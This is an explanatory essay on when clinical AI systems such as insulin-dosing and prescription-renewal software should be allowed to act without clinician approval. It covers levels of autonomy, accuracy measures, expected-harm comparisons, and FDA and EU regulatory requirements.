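# Why autonomous AI in clinical decisions needs tested data and clinicians' trust before deployment

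## Autonomous clinical AI and the argument for restricting it

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) mostly to advise clinicians and, in a few places, to act instead of them. For example, some software scans a patient's record for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and displays a warning. The nurse who reads it may examine the patient, call a doctor or ignore it. In a Utah pilot, by contrast, software can renew prescriptions. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) describes how a patient picks a medicine from a list of past prescriptions and answers clinical questions. If the software finds a refill appropriate, it sends the prescription straight to the pharmacy. Physicians oversee the early renewals, but the plan is to end that oversight. After that, no clinician will have to review a renewal before the pharmacy receives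 it unless the software refers the case to a doctor.

The alert is an example of decision support, meaning a system that advises a clinician, who then decides. The renewal, once the early checks stop, is an example of autonomous clinical AI, meaning a system whose output takes effect on a patient's care without a clinician approving that case first. Setting the rules in advance or reading a log of the decisions a week later does not count as approving the case. The distinction does not depend on how sophisticated the software is, so even a simple set of rules is autonomous if it changes a dose without this approval.

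### Levels of autonomy

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) sorts the arrangements between an on-screen warning and an unsupervised prescription into five levels. The table illustrates each level with an example from blood-pressure treatment, adapted from a similar scale by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which evaluates digital health products. PHTI held a workshop on autonomous care with health systems, insurers, developers and federal agencies in November 2025.

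| Level | Who authorises the action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | The clinician, who works out what to do | A device charts a patient's blood-pressure readings |
| A1, advisory decision support | The clinician, who accepts or rejects the advice | Software suggests a higher dose; the doctor writes the prescription |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | The clinician, who confirms each case | Software fills in the new prescription, which goes out when the doctor signs |
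| A3, bounded delegated action | Nobody in the individual case; clinicians set the limits beforehand | Software tells the patient to change the dose under an approved algorithm; clinicians step in if a reading crosses a safety threshold |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Nobody in the individual case | Software starts and adjusts prescriptions over months and revises its own plan |

Liu and Liu stress two boundaries on this scale. The first, between A1 and A2, is the action-enablement boundary. At A2 the software produces something a computer can carry out, such as a completed order, and a clinician must give explicit, informed authorisation for that case before the order is sent. The clinician still signs the order but now checks it instead of composing it. The second, between A2 and A3, is the delegation boundary, beyond which the action goes ahead without authorisation at the time.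 A3 and A4 are therefore the autonomous levels. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* makes the same distinction, treating drafting a set of orders for a clinician's approval and placing those orders as different levels of agency.

A level applies to a task and an action within a particular workflow, and one product can have several levels. The Utah software is at A2 during the pilot's first phase, when a physician reviews every recommendation, as TechTarget reported in *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. It would move to A3 if those reviews stopped, even with no change to its code. UpDoc, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in 2025, gives insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes and is close to a pure case of A3. Rajiva Gupta, a hospital physician in Gurgaon, explains in Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison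 nor panacea for doctors* that clinicians set the targets and limits, and the system may withhold advice or direct the patient to seek help.

*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* offers another scale, which runs from L0 to L5 and places the critical transition at L3, where the AI goes from giving advice to carrying out tasks delegated to it. The billing codes that American providers use also include an "autonomous" category, but they sort services by how much of the clinical work the algorithm performs, according to the National Law Review article *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition*. A program that interprets a heart tracing unaided could count as autonomous for billing even if a cardiologist still decides what to do about the result. The scale of Liu and Liu fits the argument for restriction better because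 that argument concerns authority.

Most products on sale remain at the lower levels of autonomy. PHTI describes supervised autonomy in blood-pressure care as limited in practice and full autonomy as hypothetical. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* states that humans still substantially supervise current deployments, and that existing governance frameworks do not define how oversight should change as autonomy grows. Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional, and A1 or A2 as the right permanent level for some tasks.

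### Measures of accuracy

Disputes over whether a system should have A3 authority usually begin with its accuracy, but a system can do well on one measure of accuracy and poorly on another. In a hypothetical example, a model flags patients for a condition in a group of 1,000, of whom 100 have it. A reference standard, the best available method of diagnosis (such as a biopsy), determines which patients have the condition.

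| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 810 of 900, also 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition or go on to develop it. Here it is 90 of 180, or 50%, so half the flags are wrong even though sensitivity and specificity are both high.

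PPV depends heavily on how common the condition is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If the same model moves from a specialist clinic to a screening programme where only 10 people in 1,000 have the condition, its PPV drops to about 8%. With sensitivity and specificity unchanged, it flags 9 of those 10 people but also 99 of the 990 healthy ones, so only 9 of its 108 flags are correct. A clinician who checks every flag does 99 needless reviews, whereas a system that starts treatment by itself treats 99 healthy people. Among the patients the model clears, 10 of 820 (1.2%) have the condition in the clinic, compared with 1 of 892 (0.1%) in the screening programme. The same model could therefore be a poor candidate for treating people by itself but a better one for clearing them by itself.

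Many models produce a score, and the hospital chooses the cut-off above which a patient is flagged. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures performance without fixing a cut-off. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 100 ill and 900 healthy patients in the table form 90,000 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. If the ill patient has the higher score in 81,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.90.

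The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Suppose the model gives 200 patients a 20% risk. If it is well calibrated, about 40 of them have the condition. If only 20 do, the real risk is 10% and the model has doubled it. Doubling every patient's risk does not change their order, so the AUROC stays the same. But a system instructed to start treatment at a 15% risk would treat all 200 patients when it should treat none.

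### The argument for restriction

The case for withholding A3 and A4 authority has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Accuracy that someone measured in one place may not hold in another.
2. An autonomous error reaches the patient with no clinician in between, and the system repeats it in every similar case.
3. Review by clinicians protects patients only if the reviewers can tell right outputs from wrong ones.
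4. A hospital or regulator should therefore withhold authority over a task until it has evidence on each of these points.

As the PPV calculation showed, a system's PPV can change between hospitals even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Those can change too, because hospitals differ in their scanners, laboratory routines and the way staff fill in records, as hospitals have found with sepsis alerts. Gupta argues in the Hindustan Times that systems validated in other countries may not fit India, and that clinical tasks there should pass to AI only after testing and audit on Indian patients.

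When an advisory system errs, a clinician reads the output and may catch the mistake. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* contrasts this with a program that files requests for insurance approval on a hospital's behalf, whose error is already in an outside system before anyone looks. On that account, the premise about unreviewed errors depends mainly on the delay between an action and its discovery. If a prescription renewal system handled 200 requests a day and mishandled 2% of them, always in patients with the same kidney disease, a check every evening would find the fault after 4 patients, and a monthly audit after about 120. A doctor who kept making the same mistake would endanger far fewer patients. The premise is somewhat weaker for prescriptions, because a pharmacist still dispenses the drug and may catch a gross error, though often with less of the patient's record to go on.

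A reviewer may not catch the fault, and approval from one who trusts the output too readily adds little to the decision beyond a name. Jialin Liu, who co-wrote the five-level scale, lists among the risks of generative AI its miscalibrated confidence, automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement or the evidence should correct it) and the burden of verification, which may draw physicians' attention away from their own reasoning. Fluent language makes this worse. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) cites research in which patients and clinicians overestimated confident, well-phrased outputs of language models, including outputs that were not accurate or safe enough.

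The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest body of US physicians, is the most prominent institution arguing for restriction, and its position has shifted during 2026. The policies in its *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*, which its delegates adopted in June, treat AI as an assistive tool and reject it as an autonomous decision-maker. In August the AMA published a framework that calls for doctors to remain central to care, as reported in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). Its October guidance on agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) is not binding, but it replaces the outright rejection of autonomy with conditions that a system could meet. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the AMA holds that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained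 through demonstrated performance". The AMA asks providers to establish what function the AI performs, what evidence shows that it can perform it, what happens if it fails, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who answers for the outcome.

The conclusion follows from the three premises only if we also assume that patients lose less while a hospital gathers evidence than they would under a system that proves faulty.

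### The case for faster autonomy

For many patients that assumption may be false. Nearly half of US adults, about 120 million people, have high blood pressure, and PHTI reports that only one in four of them has it under control, even though effective drugs are cheap and well established. More than one adult in five lives with a mental illness, and many go untreated because of cost or a shortage of clinicians. Only about half of patients get the care that guidelines describe. Participants in PHTI's workshop felt strongly that it is fair to compare an autonomous system with the care its patients get today, which may be no care at all. One of them warned that "setting unrealistic evidence bars risks denying care to the people who need it most".

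Delaying deployment therefore also harms patients, though this harm is harder to count than the harm from a faulty program. Suppose a practice has 10,000 patients with high blood pressure, and an autonomous dosing system would raise the share whose blood pressure is controlled from 25% to 35%. Each year of further testing then leaves 1,000 people whose blood pressure the system would have controlled, and some of them will have strokes. A regulator who counts only the harm software does will always find a reason to delay another year. The workshop's participants compared clinical AI to self-driving cars, which the public expects to be nearly perfect when the sensible standard would be to drive better than people do.

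Clinicians also make mistakes, and at some tasks they now make more than the software does. Gupta cites a 2026 study in *Nature* that tested an autonomous system called MIRA on simulated health records. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases correctly, compared with 78.1% for physicians, a difference of about 30 cases. Simulated records are tidier than real ones, and Gupta concludes that capability has arrived before readiness. Still, the argument for keeping a physician in charge of every diagnosis cannot rest on the assumption that physicians diagnose more accurately.

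The boldest claim in this case is that human review can itself do harm. According to Medical Economics, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA* that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than the two together, and that humans who step in to correct its errors are likely to make its performance worse. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a competent reviewer catches 80% of the wrong outputs but mistakenly overturns 2% of the right ones. The reviewer leaves 10 errors and adds 19, so the total falls from 50 to 29. If the system improves until it gets only 10 cases wrong, the same reviewer leaves 2 errors and adds about 20, so the total rises from 10 to 22. Review reduces errors only if the reviewer fixes more than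 he or she introduces, and a better system leaves fewer to fix.

Studies of people working with AI partly support this. An analysis of 52 studies, which Gupta also cites, put the gain from giving clinicians AI at seven percentage points over working unaided, but most of the human-AI teams failed to beat both the human and the AI working separately. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, likewise accepts that on complex medical reasoning, AI alone can outperform people who have access to the same AI, but cautions that such tests do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. The *JAMA* article, quoted in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, predicts that the gap will widen because AI is improving rapidly while reliance on it erodes physicians' skills. If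 that is right, physicians will become less able to check the AI the longer a hospital relies on them to do so.

Both sides have a stake in the outcome. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health and Vinod Khosla founded the investment firm Khosla Ventures, while the AMA represents physicians, whose work is in question. These interests are a reason to give more weight to measurements than to either side's predictions, though they don't refute either argument.

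### Evidence that would decide between them

The *JAMA* claim applies only where AI alone is consistently better than clinicians alone, and a hospital has to test whether that is true for its own patients. Advocates of faster autonomy therefore need much of the evidence that advocates of restriction demand. The two sides still disagree about how much evidence is enough and who should bear the risk while it is missing.

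A decisive study would compare outcomes for similar patients under four arrangements: current care (including the wait for it), prompt care from a clinician alone, care from a clinician with the AI, and care from the AI alone. Sumant Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, replied to the *JAMA* essay that medicine's decades of work on quality improvement are a reason for caution, and one lesson of that work is that a better process does not always produce a better outcome. A 2026 trial in Kenya supports his caution, since AI improved diagnoses there but did not significantly reduce treatment failure. PHTI's participants, who mostly argued for speed, also wanted evidence on whether the whole workflow, including devices, multiple models and human oversight, improves outcomes.

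If the AI alone did best on serious outcomes and its reviewers overturned more right outputs than wrong ones, keeping the reviewers would be hard to defend, though it could still be justified if the errors they caught were much more harmful than the ones they introduced. In the example of the system with 10 errors in 1,000, suppose that a wrong output does ten times as much harm as a right one overturned, because a patient whose renewal a doctor needlessly refuses only has to make an appointment. Without review, the 10 errors do 100 units of harm. With review, the two remaining errors do 20 units and the 20 needless reversals do another 20. Review raises the number of errors from 10 to 22 but reduces the harm from 100 units to 40. So a hospital needs to know the reviewers' two error rates and how much harm each kind of error does.

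Rare, grave errors are the hardest to rule out. If a system makes 3,000 decisions without a serious error, we can be 95% confident only that its true rate of serious error is below about 1 in 1,000, and a small pilot supports a much weaker conclusion. The workshop's participants doubted that developers could run a randomised trial for every model, let alone every version of it. The difficulty of testing limits how much evidence supporters of restriction can demand, but it also means that a few hundred good results cannot show that a system is safe.

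The right level of autonomy may differ from case to case within a single task. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the AI act alone on a defined subset of cases and support clinicians on the rest. This avoids setting one level of autonomy for a whole specialty, but it requires a reliable way to tell which cases belong in the subset, and that method needs its own evidence.

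### Trust and trustworthiness

Clinicians' trust enters this argument in two senses. The first is an attitude, a willingness to rely on something, which surveys can measure. The American Medical Association (2026) found in *AMA: AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* that 81% of US physicians use AI in their work, up from 38% in 2023, and that more than three-quarters believe it improves their ability to care for patients. They most often use it to summarise medical research and write clinical documentation. Confidence gained from well-drafted notes is weak evidence about software that changes an insulin dose. The physicians seem to know this, since 88% of them called robust validation of safety and efficacy critical to wider adoption.

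Trustworthiness is a property of the system, meaning that it does the task reliably enough in this setting to deserve reliance. Zabolotnii and colleagues draw the same distinction when they separate "black-box confidence", which rests on a professional tone and strong test results, from "measurable trust". To measure trust, they would check, among other things, whether the system performs stably under realistic conditions, whether it used the right information about the patient, whether a clinician can trace a recommendation back to its data, and whether anyone has defined what the system may not do. They compare the system to a measuring instrument, which no clinic should use until it has been calibrated. Their framework is a proposal and still needs testing, but the comparison is apt, because users' confidence in an instrument doesn't establish that it is accurate.

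The argument for restriction requires clinicians' trust to be based on evidence. A vendor can increase trust with a smoother interface or a persuasive training day without reducing the system's error rate, and a reviewer who trusts a system completely will approve its wrong outputs along with the right ones. Distrust can be just as mistaken. A physician who overrides a sound system out of habit makes the same kind of needless reversals that made review harmful in the example above. Trust still matters in practice, since PHTI's participants expected wide adoption to depend on clinicians' confidence. But for that confidence to protect patients, a hospital has to give clinicians results from its own wards, including the cases the system got wrong.

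## Choosing which decisions a system may take alone

Before a hospital collects results from its own wards, it must define what the system will decide. "Managing diabetes" is too broad to test because it covers dozens of decisions with different risks. A usable description specifies one decision, the patients it concerns, the setting and the action that follows. For insulin, it might read: "For adults with type 2 diabetes who already inject long-acting insulin at home, the software changes the daily dose by up to 20% a week, never above the maximum in the doctor's plan, and tells the patient the new dose." Once the system passes its tests, this description becomes its intended use, meaning the task, patients and setting for which a hospital or regulator has tested and permitted it.

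Changing any part of the description produces a different decision. The same patient in a hospital bed may be fasting before surgery or taking steroids, which raise blood glucose, so a rule that works at home may be dangerous on a ward. The action matters as much as the patient. A nurse who receives the software's suggested dose can compare it with the chart, whereas a patient who receives it directly will probably inject it. A hospital that approves software to "support insulin dosing" hasn't specified which of these decisions it is approving.

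### Questions that sort decisions

Later safeguards can achieve less when an error is severe or hard to reverse. A doctor can usually raise a slightly low dose at the next visit, but a tenfold overdose of the same drug may cause irreversible harm before anyone notices.

The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more patients it can affect. In the earlier example of prescription renewals, a daily check caught the fault far sooner than a monthly audit, but both could work only if the fault left a trace. Too much insulin causes a low blood sugar reading on the patient's meter within hours. A cancer that software wrongly dismisses on a scan may take two years to become apparent, and by then the software will have read thousands more scans.

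A hospital also needs a reference standard for the decision, or it can't count the software's errors. Screening photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease has such a standard, since specialists can grade the same photographs. For some decisions the nearest substitute is what doctors usually do, so a test can measure only how closely the software matches them.

Some systems can escalate a case, which means handing it to a clinician instead of deciding it. In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic describe checks that would trigger escalation, such as a search for missing data, inconsistencies and unreliable recommendations. Escalation protects patients only if a clinician is available to read the cases. If a system covers 5,000 patients and escalates 4% of them each week, the clinic gets 200 extra cases a week.

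The choice also depends on what care the patient would get if the system did not decide. Participants in the PHTI workshop wanted each locality to set this baseline, because the system would replace different care in a teaching hospital than in a clinic with no doctor.

Quick detection can make up for a fairly severe error, and poor existing care can justify accepting more risk. But the answers can't be added into a single score, because nothing makes up for a missing reference standard. Without one, nobody knows the error rate, so nobody can judge whether the other answers justify it. The table applies the questions to three decisions.

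| | Insulin dose within a clinician's limits | First antibiotics for suspected sepsis | Ending life-sustaining treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity and reversibility | Low blood sugar can kill, but sugar usually corrects it if someone acts early | A missed case can be fatal; a needless dose can cause an allergic reaction | Death |
| When an error shows | Hours to weeks, on the patient's meter | Hours for a missed case; perhaps never for a needless course | Usually never |
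| Reference standard | Later glucose readings, compared with the target | Experts' review of the record, on which they may disagree | None for whether the patient would have wanted it |
| Ability to decline | Good, if the clinic answers | Limited, because delay is itself dangerous | Irrelevant if every case needs a person |
| Care otherwise | Often a long wait for the next adjustment | A hospital team, perhaps slow at night | Doctors and family, usually with time to talk |

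### Insulin dosing and UpDoc

Insulin dosing is the best candidate for a system to handle alone, and UpDoc already does it. The FDA (2025) cleared the software on 23 December. According to the public file, the clinician still chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by typing or talking to the app, and the software applies the rule. Unless the clinician specifies otherwise, no adjustment may exceed 20%. The software can lower a dose daily but can raise it only every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, and repeated reductions trigger a review by the clinician. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

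These rules suit the risks, since too much insulin can cause a seizure within hours, while slightly too little causes harm over months. The 20% cap offers limited protection, however, because increases compound. Suppose a patient takes 20 units a day, the plan allows an increase every three days, and a faulty meter keeps reading high. Four increases of 20% bring the dose to about 41 units in 12 days. The maximum dose the clinician entered at the start stops further increases, so a clinician who sets it high to avoid interruptions has removed the main safeguard.

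In June, UpDoc (2026) announced that it had the first FDA-cleared medical software to use patient-facing large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and that four health systems had begun to deploy it. According to the law firm Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a fixed algorithm sets the dose and the language model handles the conversation. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* is consistent with that account, because it requires later versions to keep the dosing logic deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose. But neither this summary nor the company's own filing mentions a language model, and MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The discrepancy matters for testing because even a perfect dosing rule gives the wrong dose if the conversational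 software records "one-fifteen" as 150.

A newer product leaves the clinician less to do. DreaMed Diabetes' *DreaMed Receives FDA Clearance for MODI, Bringing Automated Insulin Dose Recommendations* (2026) announced MODI, an app that recommends insulin doses to adults with type 2 diabetes from continuous glucose readings. The company says clinicians need not configure the initial insulin settings or approve each recommendation. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli startup develops injection-based diabetes app, receives FDA clearance* describes MODI as a prescription app, so a clinician still chooses who gets it. If the company's account is right, safety depends more on the algorithm and less on limits chosen for each patient, so the algorithm needs stronger evidence. DreaMed, which sells the app, says many patients go months between insulin adjustments, which is a reason to want such software.

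### Antibiotics for suspected sepsis

Sepsis is harder because missed cases and false alarms both do serious harm. A patient in septic shock can die while waiting for antibiotics, but many patients who look septic have something else, and treating them all exposes some to allergic reactions, kidney damage and later infection with resistant bacteria. No single test can confirm or rule out sepsis in time. Blood cultures take a day or more and can miss a real infection, so hospitals need experts to review records afterwards to count the errors. Escalating uncertain cases to a clinician helps less than it does with insulin, because those may also be the cases in which delay does the most harm.

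Dinc and Ardic would require explicit clinician approval for high-impact decisions, which include starting treatment for sepsis. A hospital can still divide the decision. Software might page the sepsis team and ask a nurse to take blood cultures without approval, since a false alarm would then mean some lost time and an unnecessary blood draw, while a doctor decides on the drug. A narrower rule might allow an automatic first dose for patients with dangerously low blood pressure and no recorded allergy when no doctor has answered within a set time. The hospital would have to test that rule separately, because results for an alert that doctors could ignore do not show what happens when the drug is given automatically.

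### Decisions reserved to people

Ending life-sustaining treatment fails on nearly every question, and the usual way of measuring accuracy doesn't work for it. Suppose a model predicts that a patient on a ventilator has no chance of recovery, and doctors withdraw the ventilator because of it. The patient dies and the prediction is counted as correct, but nobody can find out whether the patient would have lived. Past records have the same flaw because doctors withdrew treatment from many patients they expected to die. A model that learned from those records may repeat the doctors' pessimism and score well for doing so.

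Even a perfect prognosis would not settle a treatment decision, because two patients with the same 10% chance of survival with severe disability may want opposite things. Gupta argues more generally in the Hindustan Times that automating diagnosis cannot determine whether a treatment is affordable, tolerable or wanted.

Some writers conclude that certain decisions should stay with people however accurate the software becomes. *An Expanded Framework for Governing Autonomous Clinical Systems*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, calls the boundaries around such decisions ethical redlines and bases its case for them on where trust in medicine comes from. Passing an examination establishes only competence, for software as for a medical student, and even a student with perfect marks has to spend years under supervision before practising alone. Trust also depends on licensing boards, malpractice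 courts and peer review, which all require an identifiable person who can answer for a mistake. In fields such as palliative care and mental health, the relationship between doctor and patient is also part of the treatment.

Each step of this argument can be answered. Hospitals can supervise software before they trust it, much as they supervise junior doctors. A person or institution must accept liability for mistakes, but need not make each decision; the clinician who sets the limits in UpDoc has accepted some responsibility in advance. The argument from relationships is persuasive at a deathbed but weak for a routine change of insulin dose. Gupta's argument can be answered too, because relatives who speak for an unconscious patient can misjudge what the patient would want, and software with access to the patient's past statements might predict it better.

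If so, the family and doctors should see the prediction, at A1. But the software would still only be predicting consent, and a patient who never authorized it to speak for them has not consented. This seems the best reason for reserving the decision, because it holds even if the software becomes more accurate. It also keeps the list of reserved decisions short. A hospital that reserves a decision only because today's software makes it badly should say so and review the decision when the software improves, because an unnecessary reservation makes patients wait.

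### Comparing expected harm

For decisions that a hospital might delegate, the answers can go into a rough calculation:

Harm with AI = AI's error rate × severity

Harm with usual care = clinicians' error rate × severity + harm of waiting

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 patients need a new insulin dose and that a wrong dose does 10 units of harm on average, whoever chose it. In a test on 200 patients, the AI made 4 errors, a rate of 2%. Clinicians make errors in 3% of cases, and waiting to see them does another 100 units of harm across the group. Where there is no clinician, nobody receives a wrong dose, but going without any adjustment does 800 units of harm.

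| Per 1,000 patients | Wrong doses | Harm from errors | Harm of waiting | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, at the measured 2% | 20 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| AI, at the upper end of the interval, 5% | 50 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Usual care | 30 | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| No clinician available | 0 | 0 | 800 | 800 |

At its measured error rate of 2%, the AI does half the harm of usual care. But 4 errors in 200 cases is weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true error rates reasonably compatible with that result, extends to about 5%, at which the AI would do more harm than the clinicians. Where there is no clinician, the AI would do less harm than usual care even at 5%, with a harm figure of 500 compared with 800. The break-even error rate is 4% where there are clinicians and 8% where there are none. The hospital with clinicians could therefore run a larger test. If the AI made 8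 errors in 400 cases, its error rate would still be 2%, but the upper end of the interval would drop to about 3.9%, just under the break-even rate.

Expected harm is, by definition, calculated from the best estimate of the error rate, so advocates of faster autonomy could object that using the upper end creates a bias towards delay. The reason to use the upper end is that an autonomous system repeats its errors across thousands of patients before anyone measures them properly, whereas a hospital that waits for 200 more test cases loses a few weeks. If patients would die because of that delay, the best estimate deserves more weight. A fair comparison also puts an interval around the clinicians' error rate, which many hospitals have never measured.

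Average severity can also mislead. Suppose one in 50 AI errors is a gross overdose that any clinician would have noticed, and it causes 500 units of harm instead of 10. The average severity of an AI error then rises from 10 to 19.8, and the AI's total harm rises from 200 to 396, which eliminates its advantage at the measured error rate. A test with only 4 errors would probably not include such a case.

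The calculation favours giving autonomy first to patients with the worst access to care, and PHTI's participants disagreed about whether to do that. Some preferred to start with low-risk patients, while others wanted to start with patients whose present care the system could improve most, even if they were more complicated to treat. Gupta warns that India must avoid AI-only care for people who cannot afford a doctor. His worry points to a weakness in the calculation, which assumes that the lack of a clinician is fixed. A health service that installs software because a district has no doctor may then find it easier not to hire one. The 800 in the table justifies the software only while the alternative is no care, so the hospital or health service should recalculate when that changes.

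### What US law requires before use

A hospital's own assessment doesn't replace the regulator's. In the United States, the legal duties depend first on whether the software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support software from that definition, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency currently interprets the exclusion. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, set out the four conditions that software must meet to be excluded. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. It must use medical information of the kind clinicians ordinarily discuss. It must offer recommendations to a health professional without directing the decision. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do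 not rely mainly on the software.

The January 2026 guidance loosens the third condition. Software that gives a single answer instead of a list of options fails it, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. These examples from Faruq and Deoras show how small changes put a product back under the agency's oversight.

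| Software for clinicians | FDA's approach |
|---|---|
| Recommends one antibiotic, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Does not intend to enforce |
| Does the same but also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Regulates as a device |
| Predicts the risk of future heart attacks and similar events | Does not intend to enforce |
| Predicts the risk of such an event in the next 24 hours | Regulates as a device |
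| Detects sepsis or stroke from the patient's record and raises an alarm | Regulates as a device |

The FDA considers urgency because it expects people who have no time to think to defer to the software. So a hospital could buy software that recommends antibiotics and that the FDA never reviewed, even though the hospital's sepsis alarm needed FDA clearance.

Software that chooses a patient's treatment at A3 is not exempt, because no professional reviews its recommendation before it takes effect and it therefore cannot meet the last two conditions. The FDA also continues to apply its device policies to software for patients and caregivers. State waivers for AI prescribing, such as Utah's, are a separate form of permission.

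UpDoc went through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The company compared UpDoc with d-Nav, an earlier insulin-dosing system, and submitted software, cybersecurity and usability tests. It stated in its summary that "No clinical testing was performed." Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* traces UpDoc to a randomised trial of a voice-based insulin assistant at Stanford, which ended in 2022, but the clearance did not depend on showing that patients who use UpDoc do better.

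The FDA has not yet decided what evidence to require for generative AI. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) explains the central proposal, which is to rate risk on two scales. One is what the software does, from supplying information to acting autonomously, and the other is the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that developers would first test a device's knowledge and safety outside the clinic, then confirm its performance under real or realistic conditions, through anything from a check against past patient data to a prospective study. The discussion paper does not commit the FDA to any of this. The two scales resemble the questions about authority and severity above, but neither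 measures what care the patient would otherwise receive, which decided the insulin example.

### What EU law requires, and when

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to record where their training, validation and testing data came from and how they prepared it, look for biases that could affect health or safety, and identify gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system.

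Article 14 requires developers to design the system for human oversight, so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. It does not require a clinician to approve each case, so an A3 system could comply if its safeguards matched its risks and degree of autonomy.

Neither duty binds the makers of medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus amendments, which came into force on 27 July 2026, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, including the triage of emergency patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The original date for these products was August 2027. EU medical-device law already requires a clinical evaluation, but a hospital that wants the evidence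 described in Article 10 before August 2028 will have to ask for it in the contract.

### What clearance establishes about a hospital

Clearance permits a company to sell a device for a stated use. In UpDoc's case, it also means that the FDA accepted the software documentation and found that representative patients and clinicians could operate the app safely. The FDA says in its letter that clearance does not mean the device complies with other federal requirements. Nor does clearance establish, for example, whether a hospital's patients own reliable meters, whether its doctors will enter sensible maximum doses, or who will respond when the app locks on a Sunday.

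The product may change after the hospital has answered these questions. The FDA approved a plan that lets UpDoc make specified kinds of changes without a new submission if each one passes tests fixed in advance. These changes include raising the maximum dose that a clinician can enter, changing which symptoms count as signs of low blood sugar, and adding languages such as Spanish and Mandarin. A hospital that tested the app in English would need to test it again with its Spanish-speaking patients, even though the company needed no new clearance to offer the Spanish version.

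## Testing the data a model learned from and is judged on

A vendor usually offers a hospital an accuracy figure, and the hospital should examine the data behind it before testing the software on its own patients. Developers split their records into training data, which the model learns from, and test data, which they hold back to score it. When both come from the same source, they share its flaws, so a model that has learned a flaw can still score well. A hospital can find many of these flaws without running the model by asking who collected the records, which patients the records leave out, and what counted as the right answer.

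### Where the data came from and who is missing

Clinical trial records differ from ordinary ward records of the same disease because a trial's entry rules exclude many patients and its staff fill in forms more completely. For this reason, Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) ask for the data origin, meaning the event or setting that produced the records. Their paper, *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, sets out the STANDING Together recommendations, to which more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. Some origins exclude people less visibly, as when data from large city hospitals contain few patients from remote areas or a questionnaire in one language misses people who can't read it.

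A high overall score can hide poor results in a small group. Suppose a vendor tests an insulin-dosing app on 10,000 patients, of whom 150 are over 80. The app could choose an acceptable dose for only 70% of those over 80 and still score 96% overall, because they make up so little of the test. In a hospital where half the diabetes patients are over 80, its accuracy would be about 83%. Alderman and colleagues cite a real algorithm for detecting acute kidney injury that performed worse for women because its training data was imbalanced between the sexes.

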